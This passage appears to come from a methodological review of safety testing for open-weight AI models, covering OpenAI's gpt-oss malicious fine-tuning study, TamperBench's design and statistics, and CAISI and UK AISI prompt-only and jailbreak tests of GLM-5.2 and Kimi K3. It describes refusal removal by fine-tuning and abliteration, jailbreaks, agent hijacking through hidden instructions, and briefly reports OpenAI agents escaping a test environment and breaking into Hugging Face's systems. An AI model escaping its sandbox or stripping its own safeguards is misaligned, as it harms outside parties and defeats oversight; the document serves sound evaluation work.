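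OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. One kind of fine-tuning cut the refusal rate for unsafe requests almost to zero, and the model kept its ability on general tests. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible at cyberattacks and at biology, the latter with access to a web browser.

They compared these altered models with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also used scores from human experts for some of the biology tests.

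The largest change came on questions about the stages of making a biological threat. The original gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20%. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three.

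Extra training improved performance on OpenAI's cybersecurity tasks only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI concluded that the altered model stayed below the company's "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches this level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this level, which is why it compared the altered model with o3. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

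OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do in biology, but the evidence for this is less clear. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in OpenAI's tests. On one new test of laboratory troubleshooting, both it and the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the three Chinese models. OpenAI based its conclusion partly on comparisons of unaltered models, in which another open-weight model usually scored about as well as gpt-oss.

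Wallace and colleagues did not alter the Chinese models, and acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This may make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is. A fair comparison would have required altering all four models with similar effort, which OpenAI said it did not have the capacity to do.

### Who reviewed it, and what changed

OpenAI asked three outsiders to review the method: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with the authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent.

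Some of the changes affected the experiment itself. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, created a new test with material that was not available online, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also separated the model's refusals from its wrong answers. It declined to let the model make several attempts and keep the best on all the tests, arguing that its partial experiments with this method had shown little benefit.

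SecureBio tested the altered gpt-oss as well as reviewing the method. It found that the model generally did better than an unaltered DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison, but worse than o3 in overall reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out later, and OpenAI itself compared them with the altered gpt-oss and found them competitive. The outside evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that the altered model was weaker than o3 than for the claim that gpt-oss added little to what existing open-weight models could do.

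METR (2025) published its own account in October. OpenAI had limited the review to recommendations about catastrophic risk that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or whether someone with more resources than the imagined attacker could make the model dangerous. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

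METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. The difference may come from a request for clear criteria for "High" capability, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but would not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore check much of the method, but not the thresholds OpenAI used to judge the results.

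The answers to the four questions about independence are mixed for this study. OpenAI chose the model, designed the test, had a product to release, and could hold back METR's account. But METR published a criticism of OpenAI's thresholds, and the reviewers' recommendations changed the experiment. The study was still a first-party test with partial checks by third parties.

OpenAI later relied on the result again in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, applying the conclusions to new models it had fine-tuned from gpt-oss. It reasoned that the conclusions still applied because it had trained these models without additional biological or cybersecurity data.

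### What public weights do not supply

A tester of a closed model normally has to negotiate terms with its developer. Brundage and colleagues describe private contracts that give developers considerable influence over an assessment's timing, scope and publication. These terms can be restrictive. In 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

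None of these restrictions applies to someone who downloads an open-weight model, because the developer cannot limit the number of requests, choose the questions or end the test early. For closed models, Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators inside the company, who see a great deal, and many outside it, who are more independent but see less. With open weights, outside evaluators can also study the model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues designed their auditing framework mainly to overcome the access problems of closed models, and say that only part of it applies to open ones.

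Testers need data and computing power as well as access, and Goyal and colleagues studied how far each can replace the others. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internal workings each auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was (a stand-in for computing power). They looked for different combinations that produced equally good audits. If an auditor with less access could match another by making more queries, queries could replace access to that extent.

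The results depended on the task. More queries and computing power mattered most for measuring whether simple models treated two groups differently, while access mattered most for catching a developer who had replaced the model's real answer with a false one. In the third task, detecting lies by large language models, most of the benefit of access came from seeing just one layer inside the model. Seeing more sometimes made the auditor worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies.

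None of these tasks involved removing protections, so the exchange rates do not apply here. Tampering requires some access, but every tester has the same access once the weights are public, so differences in computing power and data matter more.

The gpt-oss study shows how widely testers' resources can differ. OpenAI had a budget in the millions of dollars for a single model. Few universities could match that, so their failure to make a model dangerous is weaker evidence that it can't be done. OpenAI also had 19 scientists with doctorates attempt one set of laboratory questions and 12 attempt another, to compare the model with experts. It worked with specialists to develop detailed marking guides for its questions on biological threats, and it checked its automated grader against a biosecurity expert.

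Information about a model's training is even harder to get. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some biology-related data. To test whether the reduction mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. The two models scored about the same in biology, so the reduction seemed to have had little effect. An outsider could not have run this comparison, because it required control over a closed model and knowledge of both models' training data.

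An ordinary test score can also be unreliable when outsiders don't know what the model was trained on. If the model saw the test questions during training, it may remember the answers, and an outsider usually has no direct way to check. Writing new questions avoids this problem but takes more of experts' time.

### Legal limits on testers

Testers who are independent of a developer are still bound by the law, and the first constraint is the model's licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows people to modify and redistribute the work, together with a separate usage policy. Other developers write their own terms, as Meta does in the licence and acceptable-use policy for its Llama models. If such terms forbid users to circumvent safety measures, a literal reading could prohibit the test itself, even when the tester means to report the weakness.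 Terms can change between versions, so a tester needs to read those for the exact model.

Some tests can be illegal even if the model's licence allows them. In the United States and the United Kingdom, it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, and a research purpose does not by itself make it lawful. Testers therefore cannot measure this danger in altered image generators by the usual method of requesting examples and counting how many the model produces. They have to leave the category out, use lawful indirect evidence, or work with an organisation that has legal authority to handle the material.

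The UK government proposed a partial solution in November 2025, an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such images. A university team or newsroom would not gain this protection just by having good intentions.

A more general proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects testers from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Participants at the workshop described by Stanford HAI called for one to cover third-party evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to good-faith work that follows established best practice, so that careless testers remain liable for harm. A developer could offer some protection by promising not to enforce its licence against testers, but only legislation could exempt them from criminal law.

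Some proposals would also certify the testers. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of public companies. AEF-1, an existing standard for AI evaluators, already requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Goyal and colleagues point to proposed federal audit requirements for leading AI companies, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026.

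Accreditation could determine whose audits a regulator accepts, but it would do much less to control who tests open-weight models, because unaccredited testers can download the same files.

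## How a test of altered weights is designed

After downloading a model's weights, a tester must make several decisions, each of which limits the conclusions the results can support. The tester must specify what kind of attacker the test imitates, fix the exact version of the model and measure its baseline. The next decisions are which kinds of tampering to cover, how many attempts to make and what to measure after each one. Finally, the tester must choose which attempt to report and decide what to do with the altered models.

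TamperBench is a useful example because Hossain and colleagues explain most of these decisions. They also changed some of them between an early version of their paper and the final one, which they presented in 2026 at KDD, a data-mining conference. One defence looks much better in the early version.

### The attacker

A description of the attacker should cover what the attacker wants, what they can access, and how much skill, money and data they have. Without it, readers can't tell whether an attack failed because the protection is strong or because the tester imitated someone with only an afternoon to work.

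Hossain and colleagues define their attackers by intent and access. The malicious attacker can change any of the weights and wants a model that answers harmful requests and still works well. They also consider a developer who adapts a model for a harmless job and accidentally damages its refusals. They do not specify an attacker's money or skill, so in practice the size of the search determines how capable the attacker is.

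The early version put the malicious attacker at an unnecessary disadvantage. Some of its attacks came from research on companies' fine-tuning services, where an attacker has to hide a little harmful data among a lot of harmless data to get past the company's checks. Nobody checks what people do with weights they have downloaded, so in the final version Hossain and colleagues trained on harmful data alone.

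Testers can also assume too small a budget for the attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a tester who stops after a hundred steps is imitating an attacker who gives up very early. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training data, but Casper and colleagues consider this unclear.

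The assumed attacker also has to suit the models being tested. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) assume an attacker who wants to recover dangerous biological knowledge removed from a model. But eight of the eleven models they test are ordinary releases with no added defence. Their safety score is the share of biology questions a model gets wrong, so an ordinary model can score well because it never knew much biology.

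### The exact model and its baseline

The name "Llama 3" could refer to any of dozens of files, which differ in size, release, training and compression. A tester who does not record the exact file may compare an altered copy of one with the baseline of another and mistake the difference for an effect of tampering.

The set-up used to run the model matters too. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two set-ups of the same open-weight model. One was the developer's service, with step-by-step reasoning on and a filter active. The other used the official weights in compressed form on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. This comparison can show whether the set-up matters overall, but not which change was responsible, because the host, the reasoning and the filter all changed together.

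Dahlgren and Muhamed tested three versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that researchers had trained to resist tampering, but their undefended baseline was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later release. The best of the three scored 0.321 and the baseline scored 0.316. That small advantage could come from the defence or from the difference between the two releases. It could also easily be chance, since they used only 100 questions per benchmark.

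Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the original model. They also used the weights that each defence's inventors had published, so a failure could not be due to a faulty copy.

### Which kinds of tampering to cover

TamperBench covers nine kinds of tampering. Six are forms of malicious fine-tuning, and two imitate accidental damage by fine-tuning on harmless text. The last manipulates the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights.

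A tester who tries only one kind of tampering may mistake resistance to that attack for resistance in general. Casper and colleagues report that protections which withstand some kinds of tampering can fail against others. They add that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant models against some kinds, such as merging them with other models or compressing them.

TamperBench does not cover those either. It also leaves out abliteration, a notable gap because Hossain and colleagues themselves mention it as a cheap way to tamper with models. In CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism describes an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated models in a pilot test.

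Adding an attack can raise a model's worst-case score but never lower it. The missing attacks could therefore undermine a finding that some defence works, but not a finding that every model is vulnerable.

### The search budget

Fine-tuning has many settings, and a poor choice can make an attack fail even on a weakly protected model. Testers therefore try many combinations. The search budget is the number of attempts they make and the computing power and expertise they put into them.

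Hossain and colleagues made 40 attempts for each model and each kind of fine-tuning, using software that chose new settings based on earlier results. For the attack on internal signals, they used settings that had worked in earlier research instead of searching for new ones, because each run required roughly seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack. In total, they made 321 attempts per model, or 6,741 across all 21 models.

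A failed search is weaker evidence than it looks. If a share $p$ of all possible settings would succeed, and a tester tries $n$ of them at random, the chance of missing every one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a tester tries 40 settings at random, there is a 13% chance of missing an attack that works at 5% of settings, and a 67% chance of missing one that works at 1%. After 40 failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that at most about 7% of settings work. A guided search like TamperBench's should do better than a random one, but an attacker can always search for longer than the tester did.

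Testers also need comparable budgets when they compare models or attacks. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of defences against malicious instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads, tests every defence against the same attack to keep the comparison fair. In tampering tests, equal budgets matter more than identical attacks, because settings that defeat one model may fail on another. In TamperBench, the attack on internal signals had only mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But TamperBench tried one set of settings for that attack and 40 for the others, so the result doesn't show that this kind of attack is weaker.

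The number of attempts an attack needs is a useful result in itself. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes measuring prompt attacks by the predicted number of attempts needed to succeed on a chosen share of harmful requests, such as 90%. A similar figure would help with tampering, because two models may have the same worst-case score even if one model's protections fail on the second attempt and the other's on the thirty-ninth.

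Alongside the worst case, Hossain and colleagues report the average of a model's scores across the malicious attacks. They suggest that this average reflects how much computing an attacker might need to find an attack that works. It is only a rough measure, because each score is the best that the search found for that attack, so the average does not show how many of the 40 attempts succeeded.

The budget also includes the amount of training data. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues tried three variants of one fine-tuning attack, with 70 attempts each. Letting the search choose among more training algorithms did not help. A much larger set of harmful examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

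### What to measure after each attempt

Hossain and colleagues measured both harmfulness and capability after every attempt. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automated grader, and capability with 560 MMLU-Pro questions. A tester who searched on harmfulness alone and checked capability only at the end might be left with a broken model, as in the Qwen3-8B case, and would have no capability scores for the alternatives.

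Measuring only at the end of an attempt also hides how long a protection lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model which stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They therefore tested each model every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning. At each step $t$ they multiplied safety $S$ by capability $C$:

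$$\text{score}(t) = S(t) \times C(t)$$

The final result is the area under this curve, which is larger for models that stay both safe and capable. In the tests, models did not decline steadily and sometimes recovered for a while, so a single measurement could easily be unrepresentative.

Multiplying the safety and capability scores can hide what went wrong, however. The Llama model hardened with TAR, the training method described earlier, averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. Guessing on the four-option safety questions would score about 0.75, so the model answered fewer of them correctly than guessing would and probably wasn't giving valid answers at all. The low overall score is still fair, but the high safety score is weak evidence of how well the model is protected.

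### Which attempt to report

From each set of 40 attempts, Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful one that stayed within their 10% limit on lost capability. This rule suits a test that models a determined attacker, who would also keep the best result. But it can overstate the score, because choosing the highest one favours attempts that did well partly by luck.

To illustrate the size of this error, suppose that a test has 300 harmful requests and that 40 altered models would each comply with exactly 80% of requests in the long run. Each model's measured rate would typically be off by about 2.3 percentage points. The highest measured rate would average about 85% among the 40 models, and about 86% if there were 320. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice the overstatement would be smaller, because every model answers the same requests and some requests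 are easy or hard for all of them.

The tester can remove this error by using one set of requests to choose the attempt and a fresh set to measure it. Only the chosen models need the second measurement, so it adds little work. Hossain and colleagues do not describe using separate sets. They searched for the highest StrongREJECT score, selected the attempt that had it, and reported that same score.

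Their other measurements are somewhat reassuring. For 48 combinations of model and attack, they compared changes in the StrongREJECT score with changes on three other safety tests. The rank correlations were between 0.54 and 0.71 (1 would mean identical rankings), so the increases were not peculiar to one set of requests. The overstatement is also too small to affect the main conclusion, because a model whose score fell six points, from 0.74 to 0.68, would still be very harmful. But it could change the ranking of models whose scores are only a few points apart.

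Chance also affects which attempts stay within the capability limit. An alteration that lowers a model's true score from 45% to 39% should fail, but on a 560-question test it would pass about one time in four. If the more damaging alterations also tend to be more harmful, the rule will favour those that passed by chance.

On the other hand, the search may have understated how harmful a tampered model can become. The software looked only for higher harmfulness, and the researchers applied the capability limit afterwards, so it may have spent many attempts on settings that broke the model. A search that considered both harmfulness and capability might have found a more harmful setting within the limit. It is hard to say whether this error or the opposite one is larger, so TamperBench's figures are best read as approximate.

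### Containing or deleting the altered models

A successful test produces a working model without its protections. TamperBench's software saves each model it fine-tunes, and the full experiment involved 6,720 fine-tuning attempts. Hossain and colleagues do not say how they stored the resulting models or whether they deleted them.

If a tester leaves a model without its safety protections on a shared server or uploads it by mistake, other people can use it without tampering with a model themselves. The sensible precautions are to restrict access during the test and to delete the altered models after the final measurements, because a tester who deletes them earlier cannot recheck a surprising score.

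How much a leak of altered weights matters depends on the model. A leaked 1-billion-parameter model would give attackers very little they don't already have, because thousands of altered models are online and the TamperBench software is public. If altering a frontier model cost millions of dollars, a leak would save an attacker most of that expense.

### What TamperBench found

At least one attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while staying within the capability limit. Sixteen are ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and the other five are the hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues also made preliminary runs on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, but these were not a full test of large models.

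Most of the evidence that larger models are also vulnerable comes from studies other than TamperBench. Dombrowski and colleagues altered models of up to 405 billion parameters, and OpenAI almost eliminated refusals in gpt-oss-120b. Neither study used TamperBench's attacks or scoring, so their results don't extend its ranking to larger models.

The 21 models also include eight base models. As with Mistral-7B-Base, tampering can raise a base model's score without removing a protection. Hossain and colleagues read about ten answers from each of two untampered Llama base models and found no refusals. Most of the answers continued the text of the request. The evidence that attackers can remove trained refusals therefore comes mainly from the other 13 models, and one of these, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had hardly any protection before tampering.

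Comparing each base model with its fully trained counterpart gives opposite results for Llama and Qwen. The table shows average harmfulness after malicious tampering, scored by the second of the study's two automated graders.

| Model and size (billions of parameters) | Base version | Fully trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
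| Qwen3, 8 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama, 1 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama, 3 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

After tampering, the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models refused equally often, about 10% of the time. Hossain and colleagues attribute the trained version's higher score to better answers, because a model that has learned to follow instructions also writes more specific and convincing replies to harmful requests. The higher score alone doesn't show that Llama's safety training backfires. Some gaps in the table are only three or four points, small enough for luck in the search to explain. Each family shows the same pattern at every size, which is better evidence than any single pair.

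### How the defences did

Most of the defences did little to preserve refusals. After malicious tampering, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of harmful requests on average, and four of the five hardened versions refused between 9% and 13%. The fifth, TAR, refused 38%. Its average harmfulness was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, but it had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before the attacks. At least one attack still pushed its harmfulness above 0.74.

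Another defence, Triplet, looked less effective in the final version of the paper than in earlier ones. In a workshop abstract, Hossain and colleagues called it "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". In the early version of the full paper, Triplet lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks by 0.25. In the final version, by the second grader's scores, the average was 0.70 with Triplet and 0.76 without it. The stronger attacks are a likely reason for the smaller benefit, but other parts of the experiment also changed.

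Hossain and colleagues also wrote their own versions of seven defences so that others could apply them to new models. Two of these, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama 3 8B models from about 40% to about 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. CTRL's method may not be the cause of its drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage.

When a copy of someone else's defence fails a test, the defence may not work or the copy may be faulty. Hossain and colleagues therefore first tried to reproduce some benefit from each method, and succeeded for most of them. They found no benefit from a defence called RSN-Tune with either their own version or its inventors' software, which makes an error in their copy a less likely explanation.

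Some defences did help when the researchers deliberately weakened the attack. They tuned the weakened attack on the undefended model, then made 30 attempts to find settings for each defence that worked against it, without retuning the attack in response. Such a test can show that a defence has some effect, perhaps enough to stop someone who copies an existing attack and gives up when it fails. To find out whether the defence would stop someone more persistent, a tester would have to search again for the best attack on the defended model.

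### Worst cases and typical users

TamperBench's scores come from a worst-case search, which shows what tampering can achieve. They do not estimate how often people who try to remove a model's protections succeed, because most people would not make 40 attempts with each of eight methods and measure every result.

The same caution applies to its tests of accidental damage, for which Hossain and colleagues also picked the most harmful of 40 attempts. In the early version, harmless fine-tuning left Qwen3-8B with an average harmfulness of 0.34, and the ordinary and hardened versions of Llama-3-8B with averages between 0.41 and 0.62. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents would pick the settings that gave the best performance on its task. The results show that harmless training can seriously damage refusals, but they probably overstate the damage a typical company would do.

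A tester would have to report the full distribution of results from ordinary settings and data, not just the highest result, to estimate typical damage. A company needs that estimate to decide whether to recheck its model after fine-tuning. The worst case is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to release weights, because a single successful alteration can spread.

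## Government tests that leave the weights unchanged

In July 2026, the US institute CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published assessments of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both institutes ran prompt-only tests, which vary the requests and leave the weights as the developer trained them. These tests take far less work than a search through hundreds of alterations, and they show how a model behaves as released.

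### A lower bound on misuse

Prompt-only tests give a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because someone who has the weights can send the same prompts and can also alter the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its own results this way.

A released model's compliance rate with harmful requests is a lower bound on the rate for an altered version, and the bound is most informative when it is high. If the released model complies with 80% of harmful requests, attackers have little reason to tamper with it. If it refuses all of them, the lower bound is zero, and the altered model might comply with any share of them.

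The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism scored more than 130 models from 0 to 100 on how consistently they refused terrorism-related requests, giving more weight to the most serious subjects. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 after abliteration. Open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, but every abliterated model failed.

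A prompt-only test measures how strongly a model tends to refuse, but not how hard it would be to remove that tendency by tampering with the model.

Prompt-only results still matter for people who use a model as released, including customers of companies that host it. But they are a poor guide to what unskilled attackers can get, because so many altered models are online. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

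### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

CAISI tested the model's protections against helping with computer attacks using 30 private requests, each a single message. They covered planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading defences. Defenders do some of the same work as attackers, so CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in every request so that a model could not reasonably mistake it for legitimate work.

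CAISI first sent the requests as written. It then combined them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model, since a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another.

Automated graders measured compliance and detail. Compliance was the share of answers that fully complied with the request. Detail was the percentage of relevant keywords in each answer, judged against a marking guide for that question. CAISI measured both because a jailbroken model may accept a request but produce nothing useful.

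GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. A tester who measured only compliance would have missed this. However, a high score for detail would not show that an answer is correct, because a wrong answer can contain the right keywords.

On a private set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models. It complied much more often than the US models and gave more detail. CAISI did not assess whether the biology answers were accurate. It tested the US models with their hosts' filters on, as the public would use them, and GLM-5.2 with no filter, as someone running it privately would. This is a fair comparison of what users can get from each model, but it does not show that Z.ai's refusal training was weaker, because filters may account for some of the US refusals.

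The results were very different on longer tasks, where GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model receives software with a known flaw and tries to build a working attack on it. The model acts as an agent, using tools over up to 300 messages. CAISI counted how many messages passed before the model, or a filter around it, began refusing or blocking further steps.

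GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on whether a request sounds malicious. Security researchers routinely build attacks on known flaws, so a developer could reasonably want its model to help with this work. But an attacker can also get that help by leaving out the malicious purpose, which is about the easiest way to avoid a refusal. Because the model already helped with tasks like these, there were no refusals for tampering to remove.

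### How strong the jailbreak test was

Choosing the best jailbreak could have led CAISI to overstate compliance, for the same reason as choosing the most harmful attempt in TamperBench. CAISI avoided this error in a separate test of agent hijacking, in which attackers hide instructions in emails or documents to take over a model. It chose the best attack on one set of examples and measured it on another. CAISI does not describe doing this for the jailbreaks.

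The error could be large with only 30 requests. If a model's long-run compliance rate were 10% under each of 30 jailbreaks, and the results were independent, the highest measured rate would average about 22%. The real overstatement would probably be smaller, as with TamperBench. It could distort a comparison between two models, but it cannot explain GLM-5.2's low compliance rate.

The limited choice of jailbreaks has the opposite effect, because developers can train a model to refuse well-known jailbreaks and an attacker can write new ones. In CAISI's hijacking tests, none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system instead developed attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking for more rounds than other open-weight models, but for fewer than the US closed models. CAISI does not report a similar tailored search for the 30 malicious requests, so a more determined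 tester might have raised the lower bound without changing the weights.

### What 30 questions can establish

Even if a model refused all 30 requests, it might comply with a fair number of similar ones, just as a failed search does not rule out a successful alteration. The largest compliance rate $p$ that would still produce 30 refusals at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

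Zero compliant answers would be consistent with a true compliance rate of up to about 9.5% (one-sided 95% bound). A single compliant answer would raise the bound to about 15%. A tester would need about 300 requests with no compliant answers to bring it below 1%.

A model that complied with 9.5% of requests would have a serious weakness, because an attacker could get plenty of answers by asking as many questions as they like.

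The calculation also assumes that the 30 requests are a random sample of the requests that matter. CAISI wrote all 30 to be openly malicious, so the bound applies at best to other openly malicious requests. Applying it to cyber misuse in general could be badly misleading, as the exploit tasks show.

By the same arithmetic, no refusals in 10 exploit tasks would be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%, if the tasks were a random sample. All 10 tasks also target the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, so GLM-5.2 might refuse more often on other kinds of target. But it clearly does not refuse exploit tasks consistently.

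### How CAISI reported its set-up

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers under its own control, without using Z.ai's service or any other company's. It warns that tests of those services could give different results, especially for safeguards. Its account of this setup is a good example for other testers because a reader who gets a different refusal rate from a hosted copy can check whether the hosting explains it.

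According to the report, CAISI ran a compressed version of the model that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because the developer, Z.ai, seemed to serve that version to users. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each request) and the amount of reasoning.

CAISI then checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two tests, one in science and one in mathematics. Without this step, a low score could reflect a faulty set-up instead of a weak model. For example, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics lowered scores by 5–10%.

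This check is less useful for safeguards. Compression can weaken refusals while leaving ability intact, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warned, so a compressed model could match the developer's science and mathematics scores and still refuse less often than the uncompressed version. CAISI's refusal results are therefore best read as applying only to the 8-bit version. Testers could compare the two versions by running the same harmful requests on both. They could also try to reproduce a refusal score published by the developer, but Z.ai had published no results for safeguards benchmarks.

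CAISI also states which protections were active in each test. For the capability tests, it switched off the system-level protections of the US closed models. If a filter blocks one step of a simulated attack, the model fails the task even if it had the skill to finish. Leaving the filters on would have made the US models look less capable and GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier than it was. For the safeguards tests, CAISI needed the filters on to see what the public versions would refuse.

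CAISI says it tested no versions with the model-level safeguards removed. In its public summary, released on July 17, CAISI (2026) warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. That warning is correct, but CAISI's tests did not measure how easily someone could circumvent GLM-5.2's safeguards this way.

Some of these practices predate the GLM-5.2 report. In its May 2026 evaluation of another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the model on cloud hardware and reproduced one of the developer's scores. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those that gave an unwelcome result. On DeepSeek's chosen tests, the model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it looked about eight months behind. CAISI measured capability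 and cost but did not test the model's protections.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI reported on the model on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

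Most of the assessment concerns what Kimi K3 can do. The institutes tested it on all 41 ExploitBench tasks and on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table gives the results. The US average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
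|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models. It completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can sometimes get through a small, badly defended network once it has initial access. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were independent, the two-sided 95% interval runs from below 1% to about 45%. The simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

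The joint assessment reports a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report on that model, completed two weeks earlier, reports 21.4%. The joint assessment does not explain the difference. Kimi K3's 32% is best compared with the 24%, since both come from the same round of tests.

The institutes also report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. This finding is separate from the capability scores, which measure how well the model did in those attempts. For example, Kimi K3 made ten attempts on the network and failed in nine of them.

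The finding is also weak evidence of how Kimi K3 responds to openly malicious requests. The institutes learned about its safeguards while running capability tests, and they give no refusal rate for a set of harmful questions like the 30 CAISI used. GLM-5.2 refused most of those questions but none of the exploit tasks, and Kimi K3 could behave the same way.

The published assessment describes the set-up in less detail than CAISI's GLM-5.2 report and does not specify whether a filter was running around Kimi K3. This omission would matter much more if the model had refused, because readers could not tell whether the refusal came from the weights or from the host. Here, any protections that were active failed to stop the attempts.

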